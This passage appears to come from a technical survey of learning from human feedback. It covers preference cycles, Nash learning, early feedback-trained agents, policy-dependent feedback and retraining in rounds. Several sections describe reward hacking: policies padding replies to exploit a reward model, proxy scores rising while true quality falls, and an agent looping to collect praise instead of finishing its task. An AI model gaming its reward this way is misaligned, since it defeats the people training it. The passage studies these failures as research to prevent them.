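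For example, suppose a developer keeps updating a system by replacing the current version whenever a challenger wins a vote. The developer starts with A, and C replaces it with two-thirds of the vote. B then replaces C, and A replaces B, each by the same margin. After three updates, users have the original version back.

The updates could even make the chatbot worse. Suppose each one also slows it slightly, but not enough to change anyone's vote. After three updates, users have a slower copy of A, and everyone would prefer the original. This is the money pump argument applied to a group, and it works even though each person's preferences are consistent. The developer would notice the problem by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the version it replaces.

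Small changes in the group sizes could change which of A, B and C a reward model scores highest, though it would not necessarily cycle through them. If the first group grows to 34% of users and the others shrink to 33% each, A gets the highest score. A policy trained to maximise that score with no KL penalty would always produce A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. If the second group has the 34% instead, the policy switches entirely to B. In a system that retrains every month, ordinary variation in who leaves feedback could cause such a switch.

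### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to train on circular preferences. It replaces the reward model with a preference function, P(y ≻ y′ | x), which gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers reply y to reply y′ for prompt x. Because the function gives a separate probability for each pair, it can represent a cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. It also depends much less than a reward model on how often each pair appears in the training data.

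Training is then a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its reply. The goal is the policy that does best against its strongest possible opponent:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

If both players use such a policy, neither can do better by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists when there are finitely many replies and the policies can choose among them at random. The theorem does not require transitive preferences. Because both sides have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent.

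Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. No single move is safe, but a player who chooses each move a third of the time cannot be beaten on average. In the chatbot example, the solution is to produce A, B and C a third of the time each. Against an opponent that always produces A, this policy wins half the time when it produces A (counting a tie as half a win), a third when it produces B and two-thirds when it produces C. The average is half, and the same is true against B or C. When the first group grows to 34%, the solution shifts only slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C, whereas the reward-based policy jumped.

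A policy trained only to beat its own latest version might keep cycling through the same strategies. Nash-MD, the paper's main algorithm, instead trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the version from before training. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting with a KL penalty, the policy itself converges to the equilibrium. With many earlier methods, only the average of all past policies converges, so engineers would need to store the old ones. The researchers also tested their approach on summarising text, but used another language model to judge the summaries.

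Nash learning solves the problem of cycles, but it doesn't recover how strongly people feel. Without a KL penalty, it gives a mix of replies only when no reply beats every other by a majority, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. So it would always produce A for the five raters, and it would never mention the Pell Grant if 80% of the college chatbot's users preferred not to see that information.

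### How often cycles occur

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with three or more raters, at least one cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of replies grows. Their model has each rater draw a complete ranking at random, and every possible ranking has some chance of being drawn. But real raters often agree that one reply is wrong or rude. A single cycle among many replies may also involve only mediocre ones that a trained policy would rarely produce.

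Votes on public chatbots suggest that cycles matter less in practice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots. Statistical models that allow circular preferences predicted new votes hardly any better than models that don't. But these votes compare chatbots across many prompts, so averaging could hide cycles among replies to one divisive question.

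Bakshi and colleagues did find another problem with giving each model a single score, which is that the scores understate how one-sided votes are between two versions of the same model. Those votes were as one-sided as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a score gap 37% larger than the actual one. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Choice theorists expected this, because people compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. A developer who compares a new version with the old one by leaderboard score may therefore underestimate how clearly users prefer one of them.

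Other evidence on cycles comes from AI systems standing in for people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three AI judges made circular choices among long answers, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Researchers who build reward models for circular preferences have often created the cycles themselves. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both built cycles from ratings of the same replies on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, using a different quality for each comparison. Such tests show that a model can learn a cycle but not that people's preferences contain one.

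Small samples can also create false cycles. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked eight language models by their results in games against each other. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full dataset contained none.

Human feedback is especially sparse because often only one person labels each pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that a reward model trained on such data gives the highest score to a reply that beats all the others, if there is one, and suggests that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But one person's label may not match the majority's preference. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the five raters labels each pair. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle, although the majority's preferences do not.

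### How much benefit a single policy can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a ratio they call distortion to measure how much benefit people can lose when their preferences are combined. Distortion is the highest average benefit any policy could give people divided by the average benefit the trained policy gives them, taken in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average benefit they could have had.

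For example, suppose 60% of people value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. The average benefit is 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B. If everyone always picks the option they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model and Nash learning would then both choose A, which gives people less than a third of the average benefit of B.

Gölz and colleagues assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula multiplies differences in benefit by a number, s, that sets how decisively people choose. When s is 5, a person who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. As s rises, people hesitate less, and it is harder to tell from their choices how much they care. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2 in the worst case, or 2.5 when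 s is 5. For large s, Nash learning achieves this limit.

Reward-based training does worse, with a worst-case distortion of about s when there is no KL penalty. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves an upper bound close to s, so when s is 5, people get at least about a fifth of the best possible average benefit. Gölz and colleagues show that if training must also stay close to a reference model, the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with s, and that it has no limit under some ways of choosing pairs. Nash learning's distortion is still at most about s/2, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model.

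These results describe the worst possible population, and Borda count may do much better on typical ones. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews research showing that Borda count comes close to maximising average benefit when voters' benefits are independent and spread evenly over a range. Borda count also did better than other voting rules in simulations where people preferred the options closest to their own position. The worst-case results are therefore a reason to check for minorities with a great deal at stake, but they don't show that most reward models serve people badly.

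Asking each person more questions would help developers detect disagreement. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who collect only one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of people in the population. Developers could also record how long people take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

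### Whether a mixed answer is fair

Mixing replies may not please any group reliably. In the example with three equal groups, each user would get their favourite version a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. Someone who asked the same question twice might get contradictory answers.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a system should return the majority's choice when there is one, and should choose at random when preferences form a cycle. In the example, two-thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative to any fixed choice. If the system always produced A, the group that ranks the versions B, C, A would get its last choice every time. Choosing at random gives each group the same chance of getting its first or last choice. Random choice suits requests for story ideas, where users benefit from variety, but a patient asking whether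 to have an operation needs advice that doesn't depend on chance.

Developers can also avoid forcing one policy on everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train a separate reward model for each group, show several answers side by side, or adapt to each user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives a method for limiting how much benefit each group loses compared with the best fixed mix of replies for that group. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot could ask about the student's family income.

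Personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It also can't settle disagreements about replies that affect people other than the user. If some users want a chatbot to help them track a former partner's movements and others want it to refuse, giving each group its preferred policy would leave the former partner unprotected.

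## Early agents trained by live human feedback

As early as 2000, a program called Cobot adapted to individual users by learning from their rewards and punishments. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world where users moved between rooms, talked, and typed commands such as "hug" to act out gestures. Users trained it from 10 May to 10 October that year, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*.

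### Cobot's five months of training

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, start one of two versions of a word game called a roll call, or bring up sports or politics in one of four ways. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot counted a hug or a spank as weaker feedback. It applied all feedback to its latest chosen action, even if a user was reacting to something else it had said.

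Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, because the researchers expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest and didn't want them to dominate. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that Cobot took 63,123 actions, of which 3,171 (5%) drew any feedback. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and 15 responded at least 50 times. One person, "User M", responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that drew feedback.

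For most users, Cobot learned a policy close to random choice, because they gave too little feedback or had no strong preference. Its policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, and Cobot started many more of them when User M was in the room. Another frequent trainer, "User S", preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice.

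Cobot's average reward fell as the agent learned, whereas reinforcement learning researchers normally expect it to rise. Isbell and colleagues explained that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so a feature that amused them at first could later irritate them, and that satisfied users stopped responding. User M and User S, for example, gave less feedback even as Cobot learned what they liked. The researchers concluded that average reward was an inadequate measure of success, and perhaps an inappropriate one. They instead compared the actions each user had rewarded with the policy Cobot learned for that user and with Cobot's actions when the user was present.

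The total number of rewards and punishments also fell, so users had not just switched from rewarding to punishing. But both bored and satisfied users stop giving feedback, and the researchers' alternative measures don't distinguish between them. A policy could match the rewards someone gave in May but not what that person wanted in October.

Another trainer, "User O", seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one.

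### Why TAMER predicts the trainer's reaction

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people trained a program to play Tetris, in which players stack falling blocks and clear rows by filling them. After each block landed, the trainer could give positive or negative feedback. The program learned to predict this feedback from how the block changed the board, using 22 measurements such as column heights and the number of holes. It then placed the next block in the legal position with the highest predicted feedback. If the trainer gave no feedback, the predictions stayed the same.

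Knox and Stone's agent considers only the trainer's immediate reaction, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up all the reward it expects in the future. Knox and Stone chose this design because they assume that the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who praises a neat placement does so partly because it will make later lines easier to clear, so adding future praise would count that benefit twice.

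An agent that adds up future praise can also learn to avoid finishing its task. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and trace it to people's tendency to give positive feedback. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door three steps away. She gives it 1 point for each step towards the door and takes off half a point for each step away, and the session ends when it arrives. Walking straight there earns 3 points. Stepping forward and back earns half a point each time, so doing it seven times earns 3.5 points, and the robot can keep going. A TAMER agent compares only the reactions it expects to its next step, so it walks to the door.

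Nine people trained the Tetris program, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game, it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best of the other methods Knox and Stone list cleared 5. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Feedback dropped sharply after the third game, and most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth. They said they didn't think they could train the program to play any better, so a lack of feedback can also mean that a trainer expects no further improvement.

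Knox and Stone knew that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. They called human reward a moving target and argued that the agent's predictions of it should give more weight to recent feedback. This lets a new standard replace an old one, but only for actions the trainer has judged recently and similar ones. The agent may then compare a prediction based on the current standard with one based on an older standard.

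### The virtual dog experiment

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people's judgment of an action depends on what the learner has been doing. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

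The researchers had programmed the dog's three walks in advance, so it did not learn. In the first two walks, one group saw a bad dog that went straight through the green squares. A second group saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the groups' reactions to the first step of that walk, which was the same for everyone.

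| Earlier walks | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish it otherwise. The bad-dog group differed clearly from the alright-dog and good-dog groups, which did not differ clearly from each other. Participants had heard in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label may have contributed to the effect. Reactions within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

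### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent and argue that the advantage function describes it well:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here s is the situation, a is an action and π is the learner's current policy. Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and then follows π. V is the average of Q over all possible actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each one. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the policy's average and negative when worse.

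Suppose a woman is teaching a household robot to put away a clean cup. Leaving it in the rack is worth 0 to her, putting it on the counter is worth 5, and putting it in the cupboard is worth 10. These values never change, and each attempt ends once the robot has acted. If her feedback equals the advantage, she praises the counter early in training and criticises it later:

| Stage | What the robot does | Average value | Feedback: rack | Feedback: counter | Feedback: cupboard |
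|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Rack 90%, counter 10% | 0.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +9.5 |
| Late | Counter 10%, cupboard 90% | 9.5 | −9.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

A fixed reward table has one entry for putting the cup on the counter, so it can't contain both +4.5 and −4.5. Averaging the rewards can even rank a worse action above a better one. Suppose the robot records 100 early decisions and 20 late ones, ignoring the transition between them. It has put the cup on the counter 10 times for +4.5 and twice for −4.5, an average of +3. It has put the cup in the cupboard 18 times, for +0.5 each time. A robot that chose the action with the highest average would go back to putting the cup on the counter.

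The woman's preferences never change, and a utility function with the values 0, 5 and 10 represents them perfectly. A developer who mistook her feedback for those values might see her praise turn to criticism and wrongly conclude that her preferences had drifted.

The example also shows how average reward could fail to rise even as Cobot improved. Advantages average zero under the current policy, however good that policy is. Early on, 90% of the robot's actions get −0.5 and 10% get +4.5. Later, 90% get +0.5 and 10% get −4.5. Both sets average zero. The average size of the feedback, ignoring its sign, is 0.9 at both stages, but falls to about 0.1 once the robot uses the cupboard 99% of the time. Real users don't calculate feedback this way, but Cobot's most active trainers also responded less as its behaviour came to match their preferences.

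### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for this kind of feedback, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In actor-critic learning, one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH replaces the critic with a human trainer. Praise makes the latest action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged.

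The researchers show that COACH reaches a policy that no small change would improve, provided the feedback equals the advantage. The trainer, however, has to estimate the policy by watching the agent. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can still perform suboptimally with advantage feedback, ordinary reward, or comments on whether an action was right. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three types.

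MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and failed at the two that combined simpler skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the comparison favoured COACH.

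A more specific test shows how TAMER can unlearn a behavior because it was praised. The researchers wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, to train it to stay, and then trained it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it one small reward, it moved forward. The small reward had lowered the reward TAMER predicted for staying below the reward it predicted for moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

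Replay, which mixes stored examples into later training to protect against forgetting, can mislead even a learner that uses COACH's rule. Once the cup robot mostly uses the cupboard, replaying the ten early scores of +4.5 pushes it back towards the counter, although the woman would now give that action −4.5. If the learner also stored what the robot was mostly doing when the woman gave each score, it could treat the early praise as evidence that the counter is better than the rack, and the later criticism as evidence that the counter is worse than the cupboard. Both comparisons remain true, so replaying them would not push the robot away from the cupboard.

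### Teaching strategy or bias

MacGlashan and colleagues see policy-dependent feedback as useful teaching, because praising a partial improvement gives the learner a direction to follow. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, see a similar effect as a bias. In their six randomised trials, 900 online workers watched two clips of programs playing Atari video games and rated each from 1 to 5. The second clip always showed the program being tested, and the first showed a weak, similar or strong player.

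In the games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated the same moderately skilled play lower after watching a strong player and higher after watching a weak one. When the researchers displayed the score in Pong, the increase after a weak player remained, but the decrease after a strong one was no longer statistically clear. Neither effect was clear when the program being rated was near the end of its training, perhaps because its play looked almost as good as the strong player's. Participants only rated clips and could not guide a learner from one attempt to the next, so the effect does not require a deliberate teaching strategy.

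The researchers then simulated trainers whose feedback shrank as a program's best score rose. In Breakout, the program's average score at the end of training fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when feedback shrank exponentially with every new high score, but rose to 40.9 when feedback shrank more gently and only once, halfway through training. The simulation multiplied the game's rewards by a number between 0 and 1, so it could weaken praise but never turn it into criticism. It shows that fading feedback can harm a standard learning algorithm, but doesn't test the change from praise to punishment in the dog experiment.

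Whether relative feedback is a bias depends on what a developer wants to know. It can show whether a learner's latest change was an improvement, but it is a poor measure of quality over time because the same rating can reflect different levels of skill in January and June.

### Evidence from language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the dog test with a language model, by asking people to rate the same reply after the model has given them worse, similar or better ones. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looks at votes on pairs of models that stayed the same and finds that people judged them more harshly over time in most months.

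Verdicts were harsher in months when the models on the site were stronger on average. But average strength rose almost linearly, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed steadily. The largest change coincided with a surge in traffic on 7 August 2024, which may have brought in different voters.

The paper found no sign that seeing one strong model made a voter's next verdict harsher. When the analysis accounted for lasting differences between voters, the next verdict was slightly milder. This differs from the Atari trials, where a single clip was enough to shift ratings, and is consistent with people forming their standards gradually. Arena voters also see a changing mix of anonymous models, so their votes can't show how people would react to one assistant that kept improving.

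As a chatbot improves, users' standards might rise, leading them to give a thumbs down to replies they would once have liked. Asking users to compare two replies can avoid this problem, because if their standards rise equally for both, their choice need not change.

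## Retraining in rounds on fresh comparisons

Anthropic used this kind of comparison early on to train a language model in rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating an assistant about once a week for roughly five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The researchers added the new comparisons to all the old ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and trained a new policy against it. They called this "online" training, although they built a new model each time instead of updating one continuously.

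The weekly rounds added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 about helpfulness that the team had collected from earlier models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the weekly data to one trained without it, but the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test with two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One policy used only comparisons from the project's original model, while the other used equal parts from that model, from a system that wrote several replies (usually 16) and kept the top-scoring one, and from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

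The quantity of data can't explain that result, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of the other new source of data. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the later comparisons may have been more careful as well as fresher.

### Why reward models fail on unfamiliar replies

If longer replies were always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the policy starts padding its replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and had seen the problem in their own models.

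Training makes such errors matter more because it reinforces the replies that score highest. If a reward model overrates one reply in a thousand, the original policy seldom produces an overrated one, but training steadily makes them more likely.

Bai and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The gap may understate the problem, since both reward models could share a flaw.

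Good replies are also harder to rank than mediocre ones. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the original model, but only 67% of those from the weekly rounds.

Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In the conversations about safety, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one in each pair. The data therefore contained many bad replies to avoid and few examples of a thoughtful reply to a sensitive request. Fresh comparisons collected under the same instructions would not have fixed this.

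### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring overoptimisation with real people is expensive, because it takes many judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

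R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The numbers α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that value. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. The gold score then peaks at 0.74 when d is 7.4, which is a KL divergence of 55. When d reaches 20, a divergence of 400, the policy is barely better than at the start, and further training makes it worse. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a team that watched only that score would think the policy was still improving.

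Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend mainly to replies outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before quality fell. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

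The curve also suggests a reason to train in rounds. If a new reward model is trained on the policy's current replies, the next round can start on the steep part of a new curve. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the example, a single run to a distance of 20 gains almost nothing, but four rounds of 5 gain 2.8. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, so it predicts that every round will help as much as the last.

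### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens over several rounds. They started with a policy trained on example answers, which I​n this field goes by the name of a supervised fine-tuned model, and repeated these steps:

1. The latest policy writes two replies to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A judge picks the better reply in each pair.
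3. The researchers decide which comparisons, old and new, to train on.
4. They train a new reward model, always from the same starting point.
5. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
6. They choose which policy to start from.
7. They train that policy against the reward from step 5, and it writes the replies for the next round.

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models under test had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. The researchers ran four rounds of each method, using eight random seeds in nearly all settings and only four in one because of the cost. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so at a divergence of 200 it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward and did little to constrain the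 policy.

After one round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. After three more rounds, each restarting from the original policy, it stayed positive at those divergences, whichever comparisons the researchers used. The reward model's average score also moved closer to the judge's with each round. But Wolf and colleagues found that the full distributions of the two scores still differed at large divergences in every round.

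### Pooling comparisons

The researchers tried training the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far (4,000 by the fourth round), or on 1,000 drawn equally from every round. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling from every round did only slightly better than using the newest comparisons.

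Since sampling also includes old comparisons, the advantage of pooling seems to come mostly from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Wolf and colleagues used different models, but 1,000 comparisons may be so few that almost any addition would help. They did not test 4,000 fresh comparisons against 4,000 pooled ones, a test that would show whether old comparisons are as useful as new ones when the judge stays the same.

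Old comparisons may also have helped here because a policy that restarts from the original model first writes replies like those in the first round, then gradually writes replies more like those in later rounds. Data pooled from all rounds cover every stage of this change, while the newest data cover mainly the last stage.

### Combining reward models

Pooling makes each reward model slower to train as the data grow. The alternative is to keep the earlier reward models and combine them, and the researchers tried this in three ways:

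- averaging the models' scores for each reply
- averaging the models' weights to make a single model
- using the lowest score that any of the models gives, so that a reply has to satisfy all of them

With the 70-million-parameter reward models, neither kind of averaging clearly beat using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every reward model during policy training, so they need more compute with each round, which averaging the weights avoids.

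### Choosing where to restart the policy

Whether training recovered or failed depended on the starting policy. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Policies trained the second way overoptimised in both of the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The data alone can't explain this failure, because policies that used the same method of sampling comparisons but restarted from the original model improved every round.

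Wolf and colleagues link it to a loss of variety in the policy's replies after long training. Less variety would also weaken the next round of feedback. If a policy pads nearly every reply, both replies in a pair will be padded, and the judge can't show a preference for a concise one. Bai and colleagues had the same concern in 2022 and collected comparisons from several versions of their assistant at once to keep the replies varied.

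The researchers also tried starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting and finishing weights. The average score improved steadily with this method, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs damaged most early on did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suggest that, with more rounds, the method might match restarting from the original model, but they did not test this.

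The drawback of restarting is that it discards everything the previous policy learned. Each new policy has to make all of its progress in 6,000 training steps, so better feedback can improve the direction of training but can't add to the progress of earlier policies. In their calculation, Gao and colleagues assume that each round continues where the last one ended, an approach that failed in this experiment.

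### Why later rounds gain less

For most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds, partly because each reward model was already closer to the judge and had fewer errors to correct. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer another reason in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter judge, and measured the best gold score that each model could produce. The gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each additional comparison helped less.

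If each round added 1,000 comparisons and nothing else mattered, the third round would bring 56% of the second round's improvement, and the fourth 39%. This is only a rough guide to training in rounds, because Aouad and colleagues took all their replies from one fixed policy, so their results leave out any benefit of collecting fresh replies. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M, where M is the total number of comparisons. Under either formula, each extra comparison brings less improvement than the one before.

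The rounds may also never settle down. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on the new replies would produce the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges on such a model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's replies. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition, as in the earlier example where a 1% change in the size of each group switched the policy from one answer to another.

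### What pooling does when preferences change

The simulated judge in these experiments gives every reply one fixed score, so its preferences are complete, transitive and the same in the fourth round as in the first. Real people may change their minds between rounds, or the company may recruit different people. Bai and colleagues mention changed expectations as a possible reason why crowdworkers' verdicts differed from those in an earlier project, since the workers had become used to better models.

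Random mistakes in the labels are a smaller problem than a change in preferences, because a change in preferences moves many labels in the same direction. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the gain still grew in much the same way.

Suppose people choose formal replies over casual ones 80% of the time in the first three rounds and 20% of the time after that, with the same number of comparisons in each round. The table shows the fitted Bradley–Terry score for formal replies minus the score for casual ones. In the last column, each comparison's weight halves with every round that passes.

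| After round | Newest comparisons only | All comparisons pooled | Older comparisons discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| 4 | −1.39 | +0.62 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −1.39 | +0.24 | −0.68 |
| 6 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.01 |

Pooled scores favor the old preference until there are as many new rounds as old ones. A company that had pooled a year of weekly rounds would need another year to reach a tie. Training can also magnify the error. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting policy that writes both styles equally often, a policy trained on the pooled scores after round four would write formal replies 99.8% of the time, although 80% of people now prefer casual ones.

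Sampling equally from every round gives the same scores as pooling, since the proportions are the same. Averaging the scores of the four rounds' reward models would put formal replies 0.69 ahead. If each model's scores for the two styles average zero, using each style's lowest score would produce a tie, because each style gets the lower score from at least one model. The methods that did best with a fixed judge would therefore be slow to follow a change. Using only the newest comparisons, which was one of the weaker methods with a fixed judge, would follow it at once.

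Restarting the policy still helps in this case because it removes old preferences from the policy's weights, even if they remain in the data. But if people now want something the original model almost never writes, each new policy has to learn it from scratch.

### Discounting old comparisons

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) proposes the kind of discounting shown in the table. Its method adapts DPO by multiplying each comparison's loss by a number γ between 0 and 1, once for every time step between that comparison and the newest data. The researchers simulated a change in preferences by switching the judge from one reward model to another, either suddenly or gradually. Their method did significantly better than standard DPO when preferences changed, and equally well when they didn't. They trained on a fixed set of dated comparisons, so they didn't test a loop in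 which the policy's own replies supply the next round's data.

Discounting gives up some of the benefit of pooling. If γ is 0.5 and each round adds 1,000 comparisons, the total weight of the data never exceeds that of 2,000 fresh comparisons. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 10,000, but the system takes longer to follow a change in preferences. A single value of γ also discounts comparisons on every subject at the same rate. People's taste in tone may change within a year, but correct answers to arithmetic questions stay correct, so discounting comparisons of those answers wastes good data.

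*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a way to avoid retraining the reward model each time preferences change. The reward model would receive examples of people's choices as part of its input and infer from them what people want, so a developer could replace the examples when preferences change. The model would first have to learn how to use such examples, and someone would still have to decide which ones are current.

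### Rounds with real users

The longest published series of rounds with real people comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven internally and released the other eight starting in July 2024. For each round, it collected new conversations, asked annotators to compare replies, and trained new reward models and a new chat model. In seven-day trials with randomly chosen groups of users, seven of the eight released models increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

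These gains continued well beyond the third round, where improvement slowed in the simulation. But Nie and colleagues had far more data and kept changing their methods, so the two results aren't directly comparable. To guard against overoptimisation, they filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't rely on either. They also checked new models with a second kind of reward model that reads both replies together.

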